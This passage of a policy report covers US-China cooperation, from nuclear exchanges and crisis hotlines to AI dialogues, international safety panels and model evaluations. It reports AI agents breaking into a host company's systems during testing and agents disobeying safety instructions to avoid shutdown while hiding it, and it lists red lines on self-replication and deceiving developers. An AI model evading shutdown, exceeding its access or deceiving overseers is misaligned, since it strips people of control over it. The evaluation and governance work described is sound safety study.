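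American visitors had also learned from the exchanges. One scientist who had twice visited the Chinese academy wrote in a critique for the Arms Control Association that Chinese hosts were, if anything, more forthcoming than American ones. This is a good argument for the exchanges as a source of intelligence, but it would have done little to reassure a suspicious official in Beijing.

Washington discouraged further contact, and Beijing broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he supported resuming the work, but General Qian Shaojun, who then ran China's nuclear weapons research and manufacturing, wanted a letter from a senior American official saying that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial." Linton Brooks, who headed the US nuclear weapons agency, found that the Bush administration would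 agree to "legal" but not "beneficial."

Qian had a personal reason to insist. Chinese media had spread the Cox Committee's accusations, and many people in China came to believe that the country's celebrated bomb designers had merely copied American work. Even the families and friends of some designers believed it. No American administration wrote the letter, and the programme never resumed.

Work with China's civilian nuclear bodies did continue. Pregenzer's *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (2011) lists a second joint demonstration in Beijing in 2005 and better protection for radioactive sources near the venues of the 2008 Olympics. In January 2011 the governments agreed to build a training and testing centre for nuclear security in Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker believes that this work also benefited China's weapons sites, through the civilian institutes, but the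 Americans had lost the direct contact they needed to check.

### Scientists who kept talking

Another channel had opened in 1988 and outlived the laboratory programme. Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, traces it to Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist who was advising China on building a particle collider. Panofsky chaired the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and wanted to talk to a Chinese counterpart. None existed, so China eventually created the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, which came to operate under a peace association nominally independent of the government.

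The American committee was private but kept its government informed, while the members of the Chinese group were all government employees. At the first formal meeting, in October 1988, the Chinese participants reported every night to Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons project, who suggested what to ask and say next. Zhu had needed permission from the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military authority, to let the talks begin. In practice, the talks were closer to Track 1.5 than to a private seminar, and what the Americans said reached influential Chinese officials.

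The meetings stopped after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, and resumed in California in October 1991. They continued after the Cox Report. By 2006 the participants had been meeting for almost twenty years. They still sometimes misunderstood each other, even with good interpreters, because they attached different meanings to the same terms, so they decided to write a dictionary.

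The National Academies' *English-Chinese Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* appeared in 2008 with about 1,000 terms. Most needed only an agreed translation. Where a term had one meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other, the American and Chinese teams wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages. Some terms meant different things to soldiers and diplomats even within one language, so the teams listed the different interpretations. The work involved working-group meetings in September 2006, March 2007 and November 2007, many rounds of email, and reviewers in both countries.

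The US Energy Department paid for the American work, although its own laboratories could not restart their exchange. Qian Shaojun, the general who was holding out for the letter, was responsible for the final Chinese review. He was evidently willing to let weapons scientists work with Americans, as long as the work did not go through the channel that had humiliated them.

According to the National Academies, the glossary was the starting point for one that the governments of the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented together in 2015. An AI group could use almost the same method to define terms such as "loss of control". It would do well to keep the option of recording two meanings when it cannot agree on one.

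The meetings' effect on arms control itself is harder to judge. Panofsky thought they had probably helped persuade China to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Wang considers their influence difficult to measure because the talks were confidential and many Chinese archives are closed. Knowledge of arms control also served China's weapons program. When the United States proposed a complete test ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded their government to speed up a series of tests and finish perfecting its warheads before any ban.

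Some of the later unofficial work came close to joint risk assessment. After moving to Stanford University in 2005, Hecker organised workshops with analysts from the Chinese weapons academy. His Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as a largely foreign problem, and changed their minds only after several visits. The two sides then worked on the subject for nearly ten years, going through possible attacks step by step to find weaknesses in defences, until COVID-19 interrupted them.

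They also assessed North Korea's nuclear programme. Hecker visited the country every year from 2004 to 2010 and stopped in Beijing on the way home. He had seen North Korean facilities that his Chinese colleagues had not, and they could compare what he described with the early years of China's own programme. Neither side had to discuss its own weapons. Hecker briefed successive American administrations on his findings and admits that they had little effect on policy.

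### A maritime agreement and a collision

In January 1998 the US and Chinese defence establishments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which a later proposal for AI incidents takes as its model. Its purpose was to provide "a stable channel for consultations" about naval and air activities, as quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*. Officers would meet to review recent encounters and discuss safe conduct. The Washington Times (2020) reported that they met twice a year. The agreement gave them scheduled meetings but not a contact to call in an emergency.

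On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* recounts. The governments disagreed about who had caused the collision, whether Washington should apologise and whether China could inspect the plane.

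On the fourth day, senior American officials were still struggling to communicate with their Chinese counterparts, according to an oral history in The Wire China. Accounts differ on whether the two sides had a hotline. The American Foreign Policy Council says that a direct crisis link had existed since 1998 and that neither the Chinese military nor the foreign ministry returned American calls. *China's air and maritime coercion*, a study from the Australian institute ASPI, says that China had a military hotline but summoned the American ambassador instead of using it. Stars and Stripes carried the view that there was no hotline and that one would have made "a huge difference". Part of the confusion may come from mixing up two lines. The governments agreed on a link between their leaders in 1998, but the defence ministries did not agree on one of their own until 2008.

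Whichever account is right, a telephone would not have been enough, because a Chinese officer who answered it in the first hours of a crisis might not have known what had happened or had permission to say so. Personal acquaintance helped a little. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, told South Carolina Public Radio (2020) that the American team already knew everyone on the Chinese side from earlier administrations.

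The 1998 agreement survived the collision but did not prevent later near-collisions. In March 2009 Chinese vessels confronted an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2009) called the agreement "evidently inadequate" to deal with the dispute. The two navies disagreed about whether American surveillance near China's coast was legitimate, and neither safety meetings nor better information about each other's ships could settle that.

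### Disease, climate and banks

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expanded its work in Beijing with its Chinese counterpart. The cooperation proved useful in 2013, when a new bird flu called H7N9 began to kill people in eastern China. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence and sent samples to the American CDC within weeks.

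By the end of 2019, far fewer Americans and local employees were left to do such work. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 to about 14 since January 2017. One of those who left was an American epidemiologist who had trained field investigators inside the Chinese disease-control agency. Washington discontinued her post in 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared. The CDC denied that this had hurt its access to information. Nobody can show that a full office would have raised the alarm sooner, because local Chinese authorities were suppressing early warnings from their own doctors. But when the United States offered to send experts in January 2020, China did not let them in until a World Health Organization mission in February.

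Climate cooperation ended more abruptly. In November 2021 the two governments announced a working group on cutting emissions during the 2020s. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. Three days after she landed, the Chinese foreign ministry suspended the climate talks and cooperation on drugs and crime, and cancelled the meetings under the maritime agreement, although none of these bodies had caused the dispute.

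The two presidents revived the climate talks when they met in Bali that November, and a year later their governments formally launched the working group. The military talks took longer to resume. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the American side was pleased to see the Chinese military taking part in the maritime working group again in April 2024.

The US Treasury and the People's Bank of China set up the newest of these bodies, the Financial Working Group, in September 2023. Its officials met regularly, and specialists held technical exchanges and ran an exercise on what each country would do if a very large bank failed. In August 2024 the two sides exchanged letters naming the people to contact in a financial emergency. In a related field, Bucknall and colleagues note that the two countries have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

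The exercise is the part most worth copying, because it let regulators find out who would call whom, which decisions the other country's law allowed, and how long those decisions would take, without disclosing any bank's private accounts. The group kept meeting after the United States sharply raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars in May 2024. But its first year included no break in relations as severe as those of 1999 or August 2022, so its durability is still uncertain.

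### Which groups outlast a crisis

| Body | Political mandate | Sensitivity of data | Product | When relations worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | Approved and supervised by both governments, formally unofficial | Very high nearby, low in the agreed projects | Safeguards demonstration, workshops | Ended in 1999 and never resumed |
| Arms control scientists | Private American committee, Chinese state employees | Moderate, with secrets excluded | Glossary of about 1,000 terms | Paused after 1989, continued after 1999 |
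| Maritime consultations | Agreement between defence establishments | High | Regular safety meetings | Little help in 2001, cancelled in 2022, later resumed |
| Disease control | Cooperation between health agencies | Usually low, high during an outbreak | Training, virus samples and sequences | Shrank through American staff cuts before 2020 |
| Climate working group | Joint declaration by governments | Low | Talks on emissions | Talks suspended in August 2022, resumed that November |
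| Financial Working Group | Treasury and central bank | High for individual banks | Bank-failure exercise, emergency contacts | Continued through the tariff dispute of 2024 |

Technical work does not protect a group from politics. Beijing suspended the climate talks even though they involved few secrets and a danger that both countries acknowledged. It probably chose them because Washington valued them, so stopping them would show anger without risking a military clash. A prominent AI group could be suspended for the same reason, and the more each government praised it, the more effective suspending it would be as a protest.

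The subject is not decisive either, because civilian bodies went on to do much the same work on protecting nuclear material after the weapons laboratories lost their programme in 1999. A commissioner of the US nuclear power regulator visited China in the spring of 2001, around the time of the aircraft collision. The difference was in the institutions. A weapons laboratory is easily accused of espionage, whatever its scientists are discussing, and the leading AI companies would be in a similar position.

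Official backing can make a group vulnerable, but it can also help the group recover. Two presidents could quickly restart the climate talks. The laboratories had no such support after 1999, and successive administrations would not take the small political risk of writing a letter. Private contacts are harder to cancel by announcement, but they can still fade. After 2013, China severely restricted foreign travel by Hecker's Chinese participants. Hecker now describes military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters as essentially nonexistent and the unofficial dialogue as limited.

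Members of Congress have also revived the accusation that ended the laboratory programme. In a recent report, *Containment Breach*, they accused the Energy Department of allowing research collaborations that help China's military. Hecker finds the report alarmingly similar to the Cox Report. An AI working group should expect such an inquiry eventually. It would be better placed than the laboratories were if both governments agreed in writing, before the first meeting, on what its members could discuss, and then recorded every year what each side had learned and given away.

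## 2019 to mid-2026: the first AI talks and the international scientific panels

The first official US-China dialogue on AI met only once, in May 2024. Private experts from the two countries had been meeting since 2019 and continued to do so, while scientists from both worked together on a series of international reports. By mid-2026 these experts agreed on many of the dangers, but the two countries' presidents had endorsed only one specific rule about AI, which concerns nuclear weapons.

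### From Bletchley to Geneva

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first major intergovernmental conference on the risks of frontier models, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. The signatories acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on research and risk assessment, as Xu (2026) recounts in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*. They worried about both the misuse of AI and losing control of it, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

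Later that month Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists both delegations. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

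Washington put technology specialists in charge of its delegation, while Beijing chose Yang Tao, the diplomat who handled relations with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government mentioned anyone from an AI company or a model-testing team in its account.

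The American delegation wanted to compare how the two governments understood the risks of advanced AI and what they were doing about them. It also complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Before the meeting, an American official told reporters that the two countries were competing to shape the rules on AI but might find some that every country could accept, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a republished Reuters report.

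China's foreign ministry published its own account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI and protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each government's account included its own complaint but not the other's.

Both complaints concerned US limits on China's access to advanced chips, a dispute that technical discussion could not have settled. The first Trump administration had begun restricting access in 2020, and the Biden administration had expanded the controls four times. American officials defended such controls as a way to keep powerful AI from a rival's military. Chinese officials thought the United States was offering to discuss safety while trying to hold back their country's whole industry.

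Before the talks, American officials said they expected no "deliverables", as Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported. The talks produced no decision or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Both governments still called the discussion constructive and said they wanted to keep talking.

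### Why no second session followed

Neither government announced a date for another session. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who now directs the China centre at Brookings, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic". He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the delegations with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. China-US Focus, however, describes months of preparation. Both accounts could be right, since months of preparation do not guarantee agreement on a meeting's purpose.

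Politics made a second meeting harder to arrange. A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the dispute over American restrictions could prevent further sessions, because governments cannot fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship. China also did not join the intergovernmental statement at that month's AI summit in Seoul, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the company pledges made there.

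President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and in February the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. According to China Focus, the administration told agencies in its AI Action Plan, published that July, to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Officials also avoided the word "safety", which had been in the title of the Geneva talks.

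Bad preparation explains a bad first meeting better than it explains the two years without talks that followed. The change of policy in Washington probably accounts for the gap after January 2025. The eight months before that are harder to explain, because the American officials who had called the talks useful were still in office. They may have had little to offer that Beijing wanted.

When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). In May 2026 the two presidents agreed in Beijing to start a new official dialogue. Xiao (2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without one.

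### The rule about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed on anything AI must not do.

The Lima statement's rule is narrow because it allows a human to make the decision on evidence that only a machine has examined. For example, an AI system could analyse radar and satellite data, conclude that missiles are on their way and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide could follow the recommendation. The statement also came with no means of verification, and it is hard to imagine one, because inspectors would have to examine the most secret software that either state owns.

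Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, a contributor to the volume by Xiao and colleagues, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks AI might also have benefits there. Sun proposes that the two countries divide the path from deployment to launch into steps and assess what AI could do wrong at each one. A joint technical working group could do much of this with an imaginary nuclear arsenal, so neither side would have to describe its own. Sun also suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the rule, and doubts that the two militaries are ready for anything more concrete.

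### The private talks

The longest-running private channel links the Washington think tank Brookings with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. They launched a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Nearly 40 experts have taken part. China Focus reports that two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, paid for the dialogue, so neither government could end it by cutting its funding.

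The participants soon found that they were using the same words for different things, as the nuclear scientists had, so they wrote a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions side by side. It came out in August 2024, and they updated it in January 2026. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the aim was partly to find out why the two sides defined a term differently, because this showed where they disagreed about the risks. For example, if an American takes "autonomy" to mean acting without supervision and a Chinese colleague takes it to mean being impossible to switch off, they will rate the same weapon differently.

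Each side in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks publishes its own reports. This makes it easy to record disagreement, but outsiders can't always tell how much the two teams agree on. Progress has been uneven. Hass recalls meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety aim for something firmer. The Safe AI Forum brings together prominent computer scientists from China and the West and asks them to put their names to a joint statement. Five meetings had taken place by early 2026, at Ditchley Park in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At Ditchley, in October 2023, the scientists called for coordinated global action on AI risks. In Beijing, in March 2024, they named five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

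- copying or improving itself without human approval
- seeking power
- helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyberattacks by itself
- deceiving its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

Deception is the red line that matters most for a joint working group, because a model that can mislead its testers makes all their other results doubtful. The scientists discussed deception again in Shanghai in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, took part.

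These are strong statements for people from rival countries to sign, but the signatories were not a random sample, since scientists who think catastrophic risk is exaggerated had little reason to attend. The statements therefore show that eminent scientists in both countries hold these views, but are weak evidence of how common the views are. The signatories' governments had not sent them and did not have to respond.

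### Agreeing on questions, then on findings

In April 2025 the government of Singapore hosted a larger conference, which produced the first Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Eighty-eight people from 11 countries, including researchers from China and the United States, signed it. They agreed on which problems most needed research, such as how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release.

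The Singapore Consensus was easier to agree on because it listed research questions rather than findings. Chinese and American engineers may disagree about how likely an AI system is to resist shutdown and still want better tests for it. A list of questions also gave governments little to act on. Although the Singaporean government organised the Consensus, neither Washington nor Beijing committed to funding the research.

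The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley conference and is meant to set out what scientists know about AI safety. Bengio chairs it, and a team of writers synthesises the published evidence with help from a much larger group of experts. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated or supported them.

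The report makes no policy recommendations. Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, told a seminar in Washington that its purpose was to give governments shared evidence, because they agreed on little, even the technical facts. He said the second edition could draw on many more real cases and test results than existed in 2023. That edition also discusses Chinese policy, including a government framework for managing AI risks and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

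China's backing was a modest commitment, since a country can nominate an expert without accepting any of the report's findings. The American position had shifted more than China's. The United States signed the declaration that led to the report, but by the second edition the US government had turned against this kind of international safety work. National institutes were still testing some models jointly, through a network that had dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025.

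### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its members review existing research and publish an annual report, with shorter briefs on urgent subjects in between. They may describe policies but not recommend them. They may not study military uses of AI, so they also leave out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns armed forces.

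On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and accused the organisation of trying to regulate a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that Lovelace also said AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate".

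The panel can't dictate anything, but it presents its reports to a new UN conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments do discuss rules. The American worry about where this might lead therefore had some basis. It was also consistent with other American votes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but later opposed a similar one, saying it might lead to a global system of governance.

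China voted for the panel and asked it to make capacity-building (helping poorer countries use and develop AI) a "core issue". At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Chinese ambassador Jia Guide repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and said countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The United States sent a working-level delegation, whose speaker stressed adoption and economic growth.

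China supports the UN but is also building an organisation of its own. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be headquartered in Shanghai. They also report that in 1,500 written submissions to the Global Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A broad UN process may therefore give less time to the most dangerous models than a US-China group would.

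The panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. All 40 members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They first met in March 2026, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presents the report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full.

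The panel's members admitted that they could not yet draw confident conclusions about several important risks. For example, studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a biological weapon, but the panel considered the extent of the danger poorly understood. This is one of the risks that American and Chinese experts most often propose to study together, and they would start with limited evidence.

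Less than twelve weeks later, the panel published its first brief. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a statement announcing the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defined loss of control as people's inability to reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The panel's simplest lesson from the break-in was that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

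The brief is a small example of what a joint technical working group might produce. Within months, a panel with American and Chinese members assessed an accident at an American company, agreed on a definition of loss of control, and distinguished what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents. However, the panel works from existing research and cannot order a company to hand over its records. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

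### Would the climate model work?

People who want an international scientific body for AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which separates scientific assessment from government approval. Governments first help decide which questions the scientists should answer. The scientists then assess the published research and write long chapters, which remain their own work, although governments and other experts comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through a short Summary for Policymakers line by line until they all accept the wording. The scientists attend so that they can reject changes the chapters don't support.

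A government that has approved every line of an IPCC summary can hardly claim later that it never accepted the findings. But any government can also delay or weaken a sentence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call this line-by-line approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

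| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Scientists | A chair and writers, with over 100 experts | 40 experts |
| What governments do | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Nominate or support experts | Appoint the members |
| How often | Every six to seven years | New editions in 2025 and 2026 | Every year, plus briefs |

The IPCC's six-year cycle would be too slow for AI. According to the UN panel, one study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 3 to 8 times as long between two annual reports, and about 1,200 to 260,000 times as long over six years. The six-year figures are not a forecast, but even one year's growth could make a safety finding obsolete before the next report.

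On 1 July the UN panel described AI systems breaking their safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings". By 21 September Bengio was saying that the conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system.

An American-Chinese group could publish faster by following a proposal that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) made for the UN panel before the panel existed. The Initiative suggested that the panel's working groups publish a report and an update every year, with special reports when something urgent happened. Each working group would release its draft as soon as its members approved it, without waiting for the whole panel.

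The IPCC's access to evidence would be harder to copy. Climate scientists rely mainly on measurements that public agencies and universities publish, while AI companies produce much of the best evidence about their own models and choose what to release. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but then relies on developers' test scores without explaining how it corrects for this. Oweke notes that four of the panel's 40 members mainly work for large American technology companies.

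Some company staff probably have to take part, because few other people have worked with the most capable models. But the panel has published no declarations of its members' interests, and Tucker and colleagues reasonably want these, along with the amounts its donors gave. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private fund supported the panel. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating it, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

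A joint working group with government members could have better access than a panel of independent scientists. CAISI, for example, has agreements to evaluate several American companies' models before release. But the companies and the American government probably wouldn't let CAISI share the results with Beijing, so the American members might know important things that they could not tell their Chinese colleagues. The Chinese members would presumably have similar secrets.

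Line-by-line approval would also work differently with only two governments. At the IPCC, a government that blocks a well-supported sentence must do so in front of delegates from most of the world. In a two-country group, either government could block an awkward finding with no third country present. The two could also agree that each will drop a true statement about the other's models.

A US-China group would do better to copy the separation between experts and governments but not the requirement for government approval. The experts could publish findings under their own names, and each government could publish a reply. The findings would be less binding on governments, but that may be an advantage. In 1959 the Soviet delegation treated conclusions that experts had reached earlier as part of a bargain, which made those conclusions very hard to correct.

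The experts should also report who disagreed. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel played down its members' disagreements, although its mandate is to document them. This loses some information in a body of 40 people from many countries, but in a group from two rival states it could hide the most important fact, whether the disagreement followed national lines.

### What the private talks changed

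The best evidence that Track 2 talks influenced policy is the Lima statement. Brookings (2025) says that its dialogue with Tsinghua had found agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed this principle. That order of events is consistent with influence, and it seems plausible that years of private discussion assured American officials that Beijing might accept such a statement.

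The dialogue's influence on the Lima statement is far from proven, however. The American government had already written human control into its nuclear policy in 2022, so it did not need private experts to suggest the idea. Sun Chenghao describes the statement as a step that followed the official talks in Geneva, even though he works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue and might be expected to claim some credit for it. The rule also required little of either state, because neither was proposing to let a machine launch its missiles.

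Chinese experts also argued publicly for a return to official talks. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Shortly before the presidents met in May, the Communist Party's newspaper described AI safety as a shared challenge. But Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model that could find serious software flaws, may have persuaded the two governments more quickly than seven years of workshops did.

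Other results have stayed among the experts. China Focus considers the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary more precise than anything the American government has written on AI terms, but found no mechanism for adding its definitions to American technical standards. This is partly because private foundations fund the researchers who attend the dialogues, while officials and members of Congress listen more to think tanks that study how to compete with China, and the two groups seldom meet.

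China has the opposite problem. Many of its AI governance institutions work closely with the state, so their researchers have a better chance of reaching officials. But foreign colleagues may wonder whether a Chinese expert is giving a personal opinion or the government's, and that doubt makes joint conclusions less persuasive in Washington. An American official could reasonably suspect that the dialogue lets Beijing influence American experts without committing itself to anything.

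R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, answers sceptics with a modest case for the talks. He told Brookings that private experts will never have more access than officials, but that they have the time, which officials don't, for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies. They can also, he said, try out an idea that a government can deny if it goes wrong.

Sceptics can reply that a government that can deny an idea can just as easily ignore it, and that both governments mostly ignored such ideas between 2019 and 2026. The new official dialogue will show whether bad timing was the only reason. Its members will need a shared definition of a serious AI incident, and experts from both countries have spent years learning how to write such definitions. If officials start from nothing instead of using that experience, the sceptics will have a strong case.

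## 2024 to 2026: what can be measured, and what tests have found

During 2026 a Chinese AI company and government testers in the United States, Britain and Japan all used the same hacking test, sometimes on the same models. Their scores were often close. But when the Japanese team changed three software settings, one model's score rose from 4 percent to 52 percent. A US-China working group would therefore start with usable tests, at least for cyberattacks, but it would have to agree in detail on how to run them.

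### How testers build an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which specifies who might cause harm and how. For example, a criminal who has a foothold in a company's network might want a model to carry out the rest of the attack. Engineers can test this scenario by building such a network and watching what the model does, whereas "AI could help hackers" is too vague to test.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested this scenario on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the simulated corporate network used in the test, called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. The attack path has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

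The testers then had to decide how to draw out the models' abilities. They allowed 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and gave Kimi K3 ten attempts. They tested American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do.

They scored each model by the number of steps it completed. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. One success in so few attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

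The last requirement is a threshold, a result chosen in advance that would change a decision, such as whether to release the model. UK AISI and CAISI concluded, without using a threshold, that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so any threshold based on it would have to account for how much harder a real company is to attack.

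### Cyber, biology and loss of control

Hacking is the easiest of these abilities to measure because a computer can check the answer. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to write attack code. The test software runs the code and gives credit only for what it actually does, checking for 16 achievements that range from reproducing a crash to making V8 run whatever the attacker wants.

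Even so, a high score does not show that a model could break into a complete browser. Japan's AI Safety Institute warned that the test runs V8 alone, without the browser's other defences (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The test also uses known flaws, so it does not measure whether a model can discover new ones.

No responsible tester would carry out a complete biological attack, so testers measure parts of the problem, such as whether a model refuses dangerous questions. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would look dangerous.

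A more direct method is an uplift study. Researchers ask two groups of novices to attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and only one group may use the model. The uplift is the difference in how well the groups do. Recruiting and supervising people is expensive, so the groups are often small. If 10 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 without it, the success rate has doubled from 10 to 20 percent. But the 95 percent interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, which includes both no effect and a large increase.

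American guidance on such studies is still a draft. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* on 24 November 2026 and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the American government's new term for advanced AI, and CAISI is now called CAISSI.

Loss of control is the hardest danger to measure, because testers need to know both what a model can do and what it would do given a real opportunity. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has worked on this more systematically than CAISI has in its published evaluations of Chinese models. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, along with cyberattacks and manipulation.

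Testers can check whether a model is able to self-replicate by giving it access to a spare server and telling it to copy itself there. The test doesn't show whether the model would try without instructions. To find that out, testers have to stage a situation in which the model would gain something by disobeying, and its behaviour may depend on small details of the scenario. The Shanghai researchers also studied agents that gradually go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, which they call "mis-evolution". A test on the day of release would miss this, because the agent changes afterwards.

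### What American testers found in Chinese models

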